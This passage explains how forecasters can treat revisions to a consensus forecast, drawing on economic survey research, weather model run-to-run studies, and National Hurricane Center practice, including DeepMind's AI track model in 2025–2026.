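Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the slope directly from the SPF's inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, averaging across forecasters before computing revisions and errors. In the published version (2015), the slope for inflation a year ahead is about 1.2. That corresponds to G = 1/2.2, or 0.45, so the average forecast moved less than halfway to where the news pointed. If forecasters update only occasionally, the same slope implies one update every six to seven months. Across 13 variables and several horizons,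 the average slope was close to 0.7, and the slope was significantly positive for eight of the 13. Pooled forecasts for 12 industrialised countries gave almost the same result.

Concern for reputation is unlikely to explain most of why professionals revise their forecasts slowly, because Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar results for academics, banks, non-financial firms, consumers, and inflation expectations taken from financial markets.

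Bordalo and colleagues then ran the regression on both average and individual forecasts. They used 22 series from the SPF and from Blue Chip, a commercial survey of about 40 large financial institutions. The longest series runs from 1968 to 2016. The table gives some of their slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

| Forecast, about a year ahead | Average of forecasters | Individual forecasters |
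|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index, SPF) | 1.41 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.13) |
| Unemployment (SPF) | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.12) |
| Three-month Treasury rate (SPF) | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.10) |
| Nominal GDP growth (SPF) | 0.56 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.07) |
| Real GDP growth (SPF) | 0.44 (0.23) | −0.15 (0.09) |
| Consumer price inflation (SPF) | 0.29 (0.22) | −0.19 (0.12) |
| Ten-year Treasury rate (SPF) | −0.02 (0.27) | −0.19 (0.10) |
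| Federal government consumption (SPF) | −0.43 (0.23) | −0.59 (0.07) |

For average forecasts, the slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series and significant at the 5% level in nine of those. For individual forecasters, it was negative in 14 and significant in eight of those. Several of the series are versions of the same interest rate, so the counts somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence.

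The constant a matters for some of these series. Over the sample, average forecasts of the three-month Treasury rate were about half a percentage point too high, probably because rates fell for decades and forecasters only partly adjusted. A forecaster who extrapolated the revisions without correcting that bias would still have made forecasts that were too high on average.

### How averages lag while individuals overshoot

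The five-member project shows how both columns of the table can be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose the members trust their own reports too much and move three-quarters of the way to them when they should move half. Their forecasts become 11.5, 14.5, 17.5, 20.5 and 23.5 months. Each member has moved 50% too far, but the average of 17.5 is still too low because no member reacted to the other four reports.

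If a member should move a fraction G but moves k instead, the slope for that member is G/k − 1, which here is 0.5/0.75 − 1, or about −0.33. The slope for the average of a large panel is (1 − k)/k, or about +0.33. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters overreact to news by about 50% on average, as in this example.

So the forecaster has to know whether a revision is to one economist's forecast or to an average of many. She might expect a one-point rise to partly reverse if it comes from one economist, but to continue if it is in the average of 40. A panel of four or five is somewhere in between, and λ could have either sign.

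Noise could also explain the individual results, since it makes λ negative without any overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues tested for this by regressing the error at one horizon on the revision at a different horizon, so that noise in a single forecast couldn't appear on both sides. The slopes were still strongly negative. The −0.59 for federal government consumption is also below −0.5, the lowest value that independent noise can produce, though by little more than one standard error.

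Not everyone accepts that individuals overreact. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Fuhrer examined individual responses to the SPF, a European counterpart and the University of Michigan's consumer survey, and concluded that people significantly underreact to new information. The disagreement matters less to a forecaster who starts from a consensus than to one who follows an individual, because λ can be positive for averages whether individuals overreact or underreact.

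### When λ changes

A slope from one period or subject may not carry over to another. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that US forecasters absorbed news increasingly quickly through the turbulent 1970s, were quickest around 1983–84, and then slowed as the economy became calmer. They also sped up a few quarters into a recession. Forecasts showed little sign of the usual lag after the September 11 attacks, which fits the scattered-information explanation, because everybody had seen the same event.

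*Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a more recent paper coauthored by the economist Roman Frydman, examines whether these regressions are stable. Using SPF inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021, it concludes that professional forecasters don't make the same errors over time. If that is right, a slope estimated over the whole period is an average of several different slopes, and none of them necessarily applies now.

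λ may also depend on how strong the news is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found the pattern in their title in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. By that pattern, a revision after weak news should tend to reverse and one after strong news should tend to continue. A regression with a single slope blends the two cases, and because it works with squares, it gives the large revisions most of the say.

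The large positive slopes come from forecasts about a year ahead, so they are a poor reason to extrapolate a forecast for a decade from now. In the survey data, average forecasts of short-term interest rates lag, but those of five- and ten-year rates don't. Bordalo and colleagues suggest this is because market prices give everyone the same information about longer-term rates. They also cite earlier work on company earnings, in which upward revisions to the consensus for long-term growth were followed by disappointment. A 2022 review by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer also describes overreaction that sometimes extends to the consensus.

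### How many revisions an estimate needs

The standard error of λ is roughly

(standard deviation of the errors ÷ standard deviation of the revisions) ÷ √N

where N is the number of past revisions. For the SPF's average inflation forecasts, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.14 points and the revisions 0.44, a ratio of 2.6. With 193 quarters of data the formula gives 0.19, close to the published 0.21.

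To tell a λ of 0.5 from zero, the forecaster needs a standard error of 0.25 or less. At a ratio of 2.6, that takes about 110 quarterly revisions, or 27 years. Even with that many, she has only about a 50% chance of a significant result if the true value is 0.5. For an 80% chance, she would need about 210 revisions. With a dozen, the standard error is 0.75, so she couldn't tell whether to undo half of the panel's revision or add half of it again.

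Yes/no questions require a larger sample because the outcome, 0% or 100%, is far from any middling forecast. At a forecast of 40%, the error has a standard deviation of 49 points. If revisions are typically ten points, a forecaster needs nearly 400 of them, on questions that don't all depend on the same news.

She can get by with fewer if she regresses the next revision on the last one and doesn't wait for outcomes. Both have about the same standard deviation, so the standard error is only about 1/√N. She then has to convert the slope b into λ, and the conversion depends on the cause:

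- If the panel is noisy, the whole correction comes at the next issue, so λ = b. Telling a λ of −0.25 from zero takes about 64 revisions.
- If information is scattered, each revision is a fraction 1 − G of the one before, so b = 1 − G and λ = b/(1 − b). A λ of 0.5 corresponds to b = 1/3, which takes about 36 revisions to tell from zero.

The gain depends on the panel starting to correct its forecast at the next issue. If the panel takes a year to notice its mistakes, this regression will not detect them.

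Most forecasters will have fewer past revisions than any of these figures, so they should move their estimate toward a value that seemed reasonable beforehand. The 22 average slopes in Bordalo and colleagues' data have a mean of 0.44 and, after removing sampling error, a standard deviation of about 0.4. Suppose a forecaster estimates λ = 0.6 from 20 past revisions. At a ratio of 2.6, the standard error is 0.58, so the right weight on her estimate is about 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.58²), or roughly 0.3.

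The prior value gets the remaining weight of 0.7. If she uses zero, λ is 0.18 and the base is 41.1%. If she uses the economists' 0.44, λ is 0.49 and the base is 42.9%. The higher value makes sense for a large panel whose members have their own sources and are forecasting a year ahead. Zero is the better choice for a handful of people who read the same reports and are forecasting a distant event.

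## What weather research found about trends between model runs

Weather models produce far more revisions than economic surveys do. A global model usually runs every six to twelve hours, so by Saturday a forecaster has seen a dozen or more forecasts of Saturday's weather and can check each one against what happened. Meteorologists can therefore test the drift weight λ on large samples. Most of their evidence suggests it is zero or slightly negative.

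### The dprog/dt rule

Forecasters have a rule of thumb called dprog/dt, the change in the "prog" (short for prognosis, a forecast chart) over time. If successive runs for the same target time show a trend, they expect it to continue. For example, if the last three runs put the centre of Saturday's storm 300, 200 and 100 km off the coast, a forecaster who applies the rule in full expects the next run to put it on the coast. She forecasts that now, so her λ is 1.

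The rule is decades old. *The Trend of the LFM Model as a Forecast Tool*, a US National Weather Service note about a 1970s model, illustrates it with a December storm in the eastern United States. The service's workstations later gained a display that showed older runs in sequence, all for the same hour, but forecasters still had to imagine the next chart, as Colin points out in *Practical Applications of Extrapolated dProg/dt in AWIPS*.

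Colin, a forecaster in Boise, also suggests why a trend might continue. Each run starts from an analysis, which combines new observations with the previous run's forecast for that moment. If that forecast was wrong, the new observations may correct only part of the error, leaving the rest for later runs. The revisions would then tend to go in the same direction, as they do in a panel that is slow to react to news.

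### Hamill's test

The rule is hard to test because weather centres keep changing their models, and a tendency in one version may disappear in the next. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, avoided this problem by using forecasts from a single "frozen" low-resolution version of the US medium-range model, covering January to March over 23 years. He examined its temperature forecasts for about 1.5 km above sea level at selected places on 2,070 days.

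He found that extrapolating the trend had little value. He also tested a second use of the rule, in which forecasters treat close agreement between successive runs as a sign that the latest one is accurate, and found that such agreement was only a weak sign of accuracy.

A sample of that size could have detected a useful λ. If the errors are typically twice as large as the revisions, 2,070 independent cases give a standard error of about 0.04. The real standard error is higher because neighbouring days share much of the same weather, but a quarter as many independent cases would still give about 0.09. A λ of 0.44, the average in the economic surveys, would have been easy to detect.

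Hamill tested single runs of one coarse model, for one variable in one season, so trends could still be useful elsewhere. His result didn't end the practice of extrapolating them. In 2017, *The Folly of Betting on the GFS and "DModel/Dt"*, a post on the weather blog Wasatch Weather Weenies, was still asking readers to "put this rule of thumb to bed". It showed seven runs of the main US global model for the same Sunday, made from nine and a half to three and a half days ahead, with no consistent trend.

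### Using a trend to find a model's mistake

Some meteorologists defend looking at trends between model runs as a way to find errors in a model's starting analysis. Grumm and Hart use trends this way in *Using lagged average forecasts and model trends to Identify initialization errors*, but they don't recommend issuing a forecast from them.

The first example is the snowstorm of 25 January 2000, which surprised cities in Virginia and Maryland after poor model forecasts. Two days ahead, the Eta, a US regional model, forecast that most of the moisture would stay offshore. Later runs forecast a stronger storm closer to the coast, because each new analysis contained a stronger upper-level disturbance than the previous run had predicted. The AVN, a US global model, showed a similar trend.

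Forecasters could have checked the cause at the time. In *Model Trends and Satellite Imagery in Forecasting*, Motta, Grumm and Mostek found a 50-knot difference between the wind observed over Atlanta and that in the Eta's analysis. Satellite images also showed the storm's westward shift before the next runs were available.

In Grumm and Hart's second example, a storm on 30 December 2000, successive Eta runs again moved the storm west and deepened it. The AVN showed no such trend, and its track was closer to the real storm's. Extrapolating the Eta's trend would have made its forecast worse. A version of the Eta with more detailed sea-surface temperatures behaved more like the AVN, so the trend probably came partly from the standard version's coarser temperature data.

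The researchers chose these two storms because the models had started from bad analyses, so the cases can't show how often trends continue. They are also compatible with Hamill's result. The 50-knot error over Atlanta is evidence about the storm, so a forecaster can include it in her own estimate while keeping λ at zero. Motta and colleagues themselves warn that a trend may mislead a forecaster who can't identify its cause.

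### How far successive runs jump

Ensembles should be steadier than single runs because averaging cancels some of the noise. Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson tested this in a 2009 study, summarized in *Forecast Inconsistencies*, using two and a half years of forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office. They compared forecasts of the pressure pattern over north-western Europe from runs 12 hours apart. They counted a "flip" when the forecast changed by more than half its typical amount, and a "flip-flop" when two consecutive flips had opposite signs.

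The ensemble mean jumped about as often as the control forecast, the one run that starts without added variations, but it jumped back and forth noticeably less often. Forecasts from the two centres jumped together much less often than the mean and control from the same centre did, which suggests that many jumps come from the forecasting system and not from the weather.

Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, introduced the measure of revision that also responds to changes in spread:

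divergence = average distance between members of different ensembles − half the average distance within the first − half the average distance within the second

If three forecasters expect a project to take 10, 13 and 19 months, and later expect 13, 16 and 22, the average distance between an old forecast and a new one is 5 months. Half the average distance between forecasts within each set is 2 months, counting each forecast's zero distance from itself, so the divergence is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 month. If they had moved to 19, 22 and 28 instead, the divergence would be 9 − 2 − 2 = 5 months. The three-month shift has a low divergence because the old and new forecasts still overlap.

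In their 2024 study of Atlantic storm tracks, Richardson and colleagues averaged this divergence over successive forecasts. They also used an index that subtracts the overall change from first forecast to last, which leaves mostly flip-flops. They studied 139 cases from 2019 to 2021, each a storm at a particular time. Each case had at least six successive forecasts, 12 hours apart, from each of three centres: ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction.

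Hurricane Laura shows why both measures are needed. The ECMWF ensemble flip-flopped from run to run and was an extreme outlier on both. The American ensemble was mostly correcting its early error and was an outlier only on average divergence. From the middle of 24 August, ECMWF's runs consistently showed a western track, and the storm then passed along the eastern edge of their range.

Laura was typical, because the centres' jumpiest cases rarely coincided. None of ECMWF's other outliers on the flip-flop index was an outlier at either of the other centres. Difficult weather or missing observations should have affected all three, so Richardson and colleagues suspect flaws in individual systems or too few ensemble members. A jump at only one centre is therefore more likely to be noise, which is a reason for a negative λ.

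Average revision sizes help forecasters judge whether a jump is unusual. The ensemble mean moves sideways by an average of 80–90 km between a 120-hour forecast and its update 12 hours later, so a shift of 85 km at that range is ordinary. For a 72-hour forecast, the average is about 50 km. The divergence between the full ensembles is much smaller, at 20–25 km for 120-hour forecasts and 10–15 km for 72-hour forecasts, because successive ensembles largely overlap.

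### What the size of the jumps implies for λ

The size of the revisions can be compared with the improvement they bring. Let r be the last revision and e the error that remains. The previous forecast's error was e + r, so the squared error fell by

(e + r)² − e² = r² + 2er

If the panel or model has no constant bias, the average of er is λ times the average of r². That gives

average fall in squared error ÷ average squared revision = 1 + 2λ

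A ratio of 1 corresponds to λ = 0. Forecasts that jump around without improving have a ratio of 0 and a λ of −0.5. The five-member panel that moved from 10 to 15 months for a project that took 20 cut its squared error from 100 to 25. That reduction of 75 is three times the squared revision of 25, so the ratio was 3 and λ was 1.

Richardson and colleagues measured error with the CRPS, which follows a similar rule. If the newest ensemble is a correct probability distribution given what is known, the CRPS should fall on average by exactly the divergence between the old and new ensembles. The fall and the divergence were approximately equal at all three centres, and they agreed closely at short range for every centre and at all ranges for ECMWF. This is consistent with a λ near zero for ECMWF's storm tracks, but it is weaker evidence than a regression because storms on which the ensemble lagged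 could offset storms on which it overreacted.

A value of λ can also become outdated when a forecasting model changes. In September 2020 the American centre introduced a new model, increased its ensemble from 21 members to 31 and widened the ensemble's spread, which had been too small. In the 64 cases before the upgrade, the centre's average divergence was significantly higher than that of the other centres. In the 75 cases afterwards, the differences were no longer significant. A British upgrade in December 2019 had a similar effect. A forecaster who kept applying a correction learned before the American upgrade might have undone too much of each later revision.

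### Spread and consistency as signs of confidence

Richardson and colleagues tested whether a forecast that hasn't changed for several runs deserves more trust. They correlated the error of the newest forecast with the size of the latest jump, and separately with the ensemble's spread.

| Correlation of error with | 72 hours ahead | 84 hours | 96 hours | 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's latest jump | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
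| ECMWF's spread | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| British ensemble's latest jump | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| British ensemble's spread | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| American ensemble's latest jump | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| American ensemble's spread | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, forecast error correlated more strongly with spread than with the latest jump. At 108 hours, ECMWF's spread accounts for about 45% of the variation in error and its latest jump for about 8%. Zsótér and colleagues had also found, over nine summer months of ECMWF forecasts for Europe, that spread predicted the error well and the number of consecutive flips predicted it only weakly.

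Over a whole sequence of forecasts, the correlation between average divergence and average error was higher, ranging from 0.54 to 0.67. Part of that is probably automatic, because a sequence that starts far from the truth has to move a long way to reach it. For the flip-flop index, the correlations were −0.30, −0.01 and −0.30, so the forecasts that flip-flopped most were no less accurate than the others.

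### Probabilities of storm formation

Whether a storm will form is a yes/no question like the panel's, while a storm's position is a quantity. *Skill and consistency of ECMWF forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone genesis* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 storms that formed between 2019 and 2023. It tracks ECMWF's forecasts for each storm every 12 hours, from nine days to one day before it formed. The forecast probability was the share of the 50 ensemble members with a tropical storm within 500 km and 24 hours of the real one.

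The jumpiest forecasts were for the central and eastern Atlantic, where ECMWF also predicted storms two to three days earlier than it did further west. The median flip-flop index there was 8.75, compared with 3.5 in the west and 4.0 in the north. Sampling noise explains some of the difference, because it is largest when the probability is near 50% and small when it is near zero. Forecast probabilities for western storms often stay low until a day or two before formation, while those for eastern storms can stay in the middle range for days.

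The researchers simulated 10,000 sequences for each of several patterns of rising probability to see how much jumpiness chance alone produces. In the jumpiest pattern, an index above 10 was extremely rare with 50 members but occurred more than 5% of the time with 20. The eastern median of 8.75 was much higher than chance would normally produce, so other causes also contributed.

For Hurricane Lorenzo, runs started at noon universal time gave lower probabilities than the midnight runs before and after them. A forecaster who noticed this could compare each run with the one from 24 hours earlier. Another likely cause of changes between runs is that ECMWF's model tends to strengthen storms too soon after they leave the African coast. The probabilities for Peter and Philippe were above 65% at least five days ahead, when the disturbances were still over Africa, but fell in later runs. Both storms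 formed, so a forecaster who extrapolated the fall would have moved their forecast in the wrong direction.

This sample can't be used to estimate λ. It contains only storms that formed, so upward revisions will tend to look as if they should have continued. An estimate would also need cases where the ensemble predicted a storm and none formed.

### Averaging the latest run with earlier ones

A forecaster who distrusts the latest jump can average the newest run with earlier ones for the same target time. Meteorologists call this a lagged ensemble, and Grumm and Hart credit the method to a 1983 paper by Hoffman and Kalnay. If the older run gets a weight of k, the base is

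B = (1 − k)C_now + kC_before = C_now − k(C_now − C_before)

so λ = −k. Equal weights on two runs mean λ = −0.5. An equal average of three runs undoes two-thirds of the last revision and one-third of the one before it. The continuity that hurricane forecasters practise has a similar effect.

The older run improves the forecast only if its errors are different enough from the newer run's. If ρ is the correlation between the two runs' errors, averaging helps when

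ρ < typical error of the newer run ÷ typical error of the older run

Suppose the newer run's typical error is 80 km and the older run's is 100 km, so the threshold for ρ is 0.8. At ρ = 0.6, the best weight on the older run is about 0.24, which reduces the error from 80 to about 78 km. At ρ = 0.8, the newer run is an efficient forecast and the older run adds nothing. At ρ = 0.9, the forecaster should extrapolate with λ = 0.4, which also reduces the error to about 78 km. The gain is only about 2 km even when the forecaster knows the best λ exactly.

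Colin tested such blends on 124 runs of the Eta model from July and August 2001. He scored them against the model's own later analyses, using the weight that worked best for each set. The table converts his average weights for the grid covering the United States into λ, for forecasts of temperature at about 3 km and of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which describes the flow at about 5.5 km.

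| Ages of the two forecasts | Height, λ | Height, gain in accuracy | Temperature, λ | Temperature, gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 24 hours | −0.34 | 4.9% | −0.10 | 1.1% |
| 24 and 36 hours | −0.10 | 1.6% | −0.16 | 1.4% |
| 36 and 48 hours | −0.10 | 2.3% | −0.19 | 1.5% |
| 48 and 60 hours | −0.20 | 3.5% | −0.26 | 2.2% |

Colin had set out to extrapolate trends, but every λ is negative. For the 12-hour height forecasts, the later analysis went against the latest trend in at least 120 of the 124 runs. But the gains depend on choosing the weight in hindsight. The best weight varied widely from run to run, and a fixed average weight gave much smaller improvements. Over the western United States, 20 of 62 fixed-weight blends were worse than the newest forecast alone, one by almost 33%.

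Lagging is most useful when each issue contains only one run or a few members. Zsótér and colleagues cite a comparison by Buizza in which ECMWF's 51-member ensemble outperformed a lagged ensemble of its six most recent high-resolution runs. The Met Office lags its ensemble to make it larger. Lagging also makes forecasts steadier, but genuinely new information takes longer to have its full effect. For example, a forecast that alternates between 40% and 50% becomes a constant 45%.

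Combining several centres avoids that delay. Richardson and colleagues recommend it for storm tracks, though they haven't yet measured how much it reduces jumpiness. In a related study, *Circular Flip-Flop Index* (2021), Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues compared an automated blend of models with the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's official forecasts of wind direction. In the last three days before the target time, the blend had large flip-flops 0.5% of the time and the official forecasts 2.5%. The blend was also slightly more accurate.

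### Choosing λ for a weather model

For a modern ensemble, λ = 0 is the best default. If the consensus is a single run or a small ensemble and other centres don't show the same jump, a value between −0.1 and −0.3 is reasonable. A positive λ needs a specific reason, such as past revisions of the same model version that continued in the same direction.

The economic surveys gave positive values, probably because each forecaster has different information. Members of a single-centre weather ensemble start from much the same analysis, so none has information the others lack. They differ mostly because of deliberate variations, which leave noise when the ensemble is small.

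This makes weather a poor guide to λ for a panel of people, unless the panel's members mostly read the same sources. The weather results also come from forecasts only a few days ahead, which meteorologists can check almost immediately. They can discover a bias like ECMWF's off the African coast within a season, while a panel forecasting ten years ahead could keep a similar bias through dozens of revisions.

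## How hurricane forecasters follow a shifting consensus

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every active storm every six hours. Its forecasters start from a model consensus that has usually just shifted, and their previous forecast is public. If they were only correcting for noise in the models, they would usually move their forecast slightly less than the consensus moved. They often move it even less, partly for the sake of the people who have to act on it.

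### One forecast cycle

A forecast cycle begins at midnight, 6 am, noon or 6 pm universal time. Berg and Brown (2011), two of the Center's hurricane specialists, give the timetable in *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process*. Satellite estimates of the storm's position arrive after 45 minutes. The specialist on duty settles where the storm is, how strong it is and how it is moving, then starts the models at one hour. She begins to receive guidance ten minutes later, holds a coordination call at two hours, and has to publish the forecast at three hours. That leaves her about 50 minutes to draft a track before the call.

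The big models take too long to run to be ready for the forecast. The noon run of the main American global model, for example, isn't ready until about 4 pm, an hour after the forecast is out. So the National Hurricane Center takes each model's previous run and shifts it until its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position. The new consensus therefore consists mostly of runs that are six or twelve hours old, and a mistake in the observed position moves all of them the same way.

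Zelinsky and Pasch (2023) call the consensus an excellent first guess and "often a good final guess" in *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, their training slides for the Center. The specialist checks the consensus before using it. She estimates the storm's current motion by averaging over the last 6, 12 or 18 hours, using a shorter period if the storm is clearly turning and a longer one if its centre is hard to find. The Center's 12-hour forecast depends heavily on this estimate. Strong storms also wobble around their path, and she tries to keep the wobbles out of the estimate.

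The forecaster then looks at the steering flow, the surrounding winds that carry a storm along. She compares the models' highs and troughs with satellite images and checks that each model's storm looks like the real one. During Hurricane Jeanne, for example, the forecasters largely disregarded the American model because they thought the storm was too poorly organised for the upper-level westerlies to carry it east.

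She decides how far to move the official track only after that. Zelinsky and Pasch call the previous official forecast a "strong constraint" and recommend changing it in small increments, because having to reverse a big change later damages the Center's credibility. Berg and Brown put the rule as "Don't Make Any Sudden Moves! (unless you really, really have to)". Forecasters try to avoid "windshield wipering", in which the track swings from side to side, and "tromboning", in which it keeps speeding up and slowing down.

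### Hurricane Dennis, run by run

Both sets of slides use Hurricane Dennis, which was heading for the US Gulf coast in July 2005.

| Forecast cycle (universal time) | Model guidance | Official track |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, noon | Consensus at the far western end of the Florida panhandle | Close to the consensus |
| 6 July, 6 pm | Shifts sharply west, toward New Orleans | Nudged west into Alabama |
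| 7 July, midnight | Little change, though one model moves slightly east | Little change |
| 7 July, 6 am | The rest shift sharply back east | Near the centre of the guidance, and very close to the storm's actual path |

Suppose, for illustration, that the guidance moved 200 km west at 6 pm and the official track moved 50 km. In the two-step formula that is λ = −0.75, since the forecaster undid three-quarters of the revision. But the formula doesn't explain midnight. The guidance had barely changed since 6 pm, so there was almost no revision left to undo, and the formula would have sent her all the way to the new consensus. She stayed where she was because her starting point was her own last forecast. A better description is

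F_now = F_before + a(C_now − F_before)

where a is the share of the gap to the new consensus that she closes in each cycle. Applied repeatedly, this rule gives the newest consensus a weight of a, the one before it a(1 − a), the one before that a(1 − a)², and so on. It is a lagged average with a long memory.

The best a, if accuracy is all that matters, depends on how noisy the consensus is. Take the earlier noise model, in which real news moves the forecast with variance q between issues and each published consensus also contains fresh noise with variance s². Let V be the variance of her remaining uncertainty about the noise-free consensus after each update. Before the next update it has grown to V + q, so the right share to close is a = (V + q)/(V + q + s²). After the update it is a × s², which is V again once the process has settled down. Substituting gives

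a²/(1 − a) = q/s²

For weather models, the evidence suggested a λ between −0.1 and −0.3 when the consensus is a single run or a small ensemble, which in this model means closing between 90% and 67% of the gap. Closing only a quarter, as in the illustration, would be right if s² were 12 times q, meaning that noise made up 96% of the average squared revision. The guidance in 2005 came from a handful of single runs, so it was noisier than a modern ensemble, but probably not that noisy. Accuracy alone doesn't seem to justify closing so little of the gap.

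The nudge worked for Dennis, which is presumably why the slides include that storm, but one successful case can't show how often guidance shifts back after a jump.

### When the shift is real

If the guidance correctly shifts by 200 km and the forecaster closes a quarter of the remaining gap every six hours, her track is still 63 km behind after a day. Forecasts of Hurricane Irene in August 2011 seem to have had a milder version of this lag.

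On the evening of 20 August, the Center moved its forecast track west, following its guidance. Over the next two days, most of the models' tracks shifted east, away from Florida and toward the Carolinas. Berg and Brown reproduce the Center's published reasoning at each step. On the evening of the 21st, the forecasters moved the track slightly toward the consensus but kept it on the western side. At 11 am on the 22nd they moved it east again, still slightly west of the consensus. By that afternoon, the guidance showed Irene turning north along 78° or 79° W. The storm came ashore on 27 August near Cape Lookout, North Carolina, at about 76.5° W, east of even the consensus. Staying on the western side probably made the forecast somewhat worse, though Berg and Brown don't give the errors.

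The same habit then helped on 24 August, when the guidance jumped farther offshore. The forecasters hardly changed the official track, and twelve hours later the guidance had moved back toward it.

Hurricane Lowell sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026, after its forecast track had shifted well to the east over three days. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI model had a substantially lower average track error for Lowell than the official forecast. The model learns patterns from past weather and storms instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Its forecast track jumped erratically at first, while the Center moved its forecast east gradually.

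James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who produced the comparison, nevertheless thought the official forecast had converged on the track faster. He was looking at successive forecasts of the storm's closest approach to Hawaii, whereas the average error covers the whole track. An emergency manager on Kauaʻi would care more about the closest approach. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, writes that the Center's forecasts in general knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency.

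### Accuracy and consistency from 2023 to 2025

Over many storms, that loss of accuracy has been hard to detect. The annual *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares errors with cycle-to-cycle changes in forecasts four and five days ahead. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official track was more accurate and notably steadier than the American, European and British global models. It was also more accurate and steadier than HCCA, a consensus that weights models by past performance and corrects their biases. It was about as accurate as TVCA, a plain average of several models, and steadier. In the eastern Pacific, the plain average was as accurate as the official track or slightly better, but the official track was again steadier.

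If continuity removes noise and little else, the official track should have about the same errors as the plain average but smaller revisions. The average fall in squared error as the storm approaches, divided by the average squared revision, equals 1 + 2λ. Two forecasts with the same error at every range have the same fall in squared error, so the one with smaller revisions has the higher λ. If the plain average had a ratio of 0.8, for example, its λ would be −0.1. An official track with the same errors and squared revisions 20% smaller would have a ratio of 1 and a λ of zero.

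The figures don't prove that smoothing doesn't hurt accuracy, though. The forecasters' own judgment may improve their forecasts, and those gains could hide what they lose by lagging.

### A new member that beats the consensus

The Center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, and by the end of the season it had a model that beat its own forecasters at several lead times. Cangialosi and colleagues scored DeepMind's ensemble mean on the same forecasts as the official track and the consensus aids. The table shows the average track errors, converted to kilometres.

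| 2025 season | 24 hours ahead | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| Atlantic: DeepMind | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| Atlantic: HCCA | 58 | 97 | 162 | 219 | 301 |
| Atlantic: plain average | 67 | 111 | 183 | 259 | 351 |
| Eastern Pacific: official | 51 | 76 | 97 | 144 | 207 |
| Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | 51 | 72 | 84 | 105 | 162 |
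| Eastern Pacific: HCCA | 49 | 80 | 106 | 151 | 225 |
| Eastern Pacific: plain average | 50 | 83 | 120 | 169 | 238 |

The official Atlantic forecasts that year had errors below the five-year average at every range. At 48 hours, their errors were 72% smaller than those of a baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion. DeepMind's model was still 18% more accurate than the official forecasts three days ahead.

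These samples contain less independent evidence than their forecast counts suggest, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same way. The 72-hour Atlantic row, for example, has 103 forecasts from at most 11 storms. DeepMind's advantage also appeared at different ranges in the two oceans. In the Atlantic it was largest up to three days ahead and had vanished by day five, while in the Pacific there was none at 24 hours and the largest was at day four. A forecaster who used the Atlantic results to set DeepMind's weight at each range would probably have given it too much weight at 24 hours in the Pacific and too little at day four.

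The 2026 results so far suggest that the overall lead is real. In Franklin's figures, which run to 6 September and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors are as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. But most of the year's storms were in the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane, while WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) counts 20 in the eastern Pacific alone.

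That one Atlantic hurricane was Isaias. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that three days before the storm came ashore, the main European and American physics models predicted landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's forecasts pointed to Florida. The Center's forecasters followed DeepMind's forecasts from their first advisory. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, their director, Michael Brennan, attributed the choice to the model's recent record and the physics models' inconsistency from run to run. Continuity didn't hold the forecasters back, since they had no earlier forecast to be consistent with.

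On 7 October, NHC forecasters moved the track east but still left it west of both the DeepMind and HCCA tracks, as EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reported. Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October.

A forecaster should certainly add a new member like this to the consensus, but a plain average gives it too little influence. In an average of five older models and DeepMind, DeepMind gets one-sixth of the weight. A weighted consensus can give it more once there are enough past forecasts to estimate the weight. The Center added DeepMind to some of its consensus aids in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). If the addition makes an aid jump, the jump comes from the change of membership and is no reason to expect another.

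She could also drop the old consensus and use DeepMind alone. Whether that is wise depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 123 km and HCCA's was 162 km. By the same rule as for averaging an old run with a new one, a blend helps if the correlation is below 123/162, or 0.76. At a correlation of 0.5, the best blend gives HCCA about a quarter of the weight and cuts the error only from 123 to about 118 km. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Dan Brown, now the Center's operations chief, told AFP, in a report published by The Straits Times, that developers trained the AI models on a baseline built with physics-based models.

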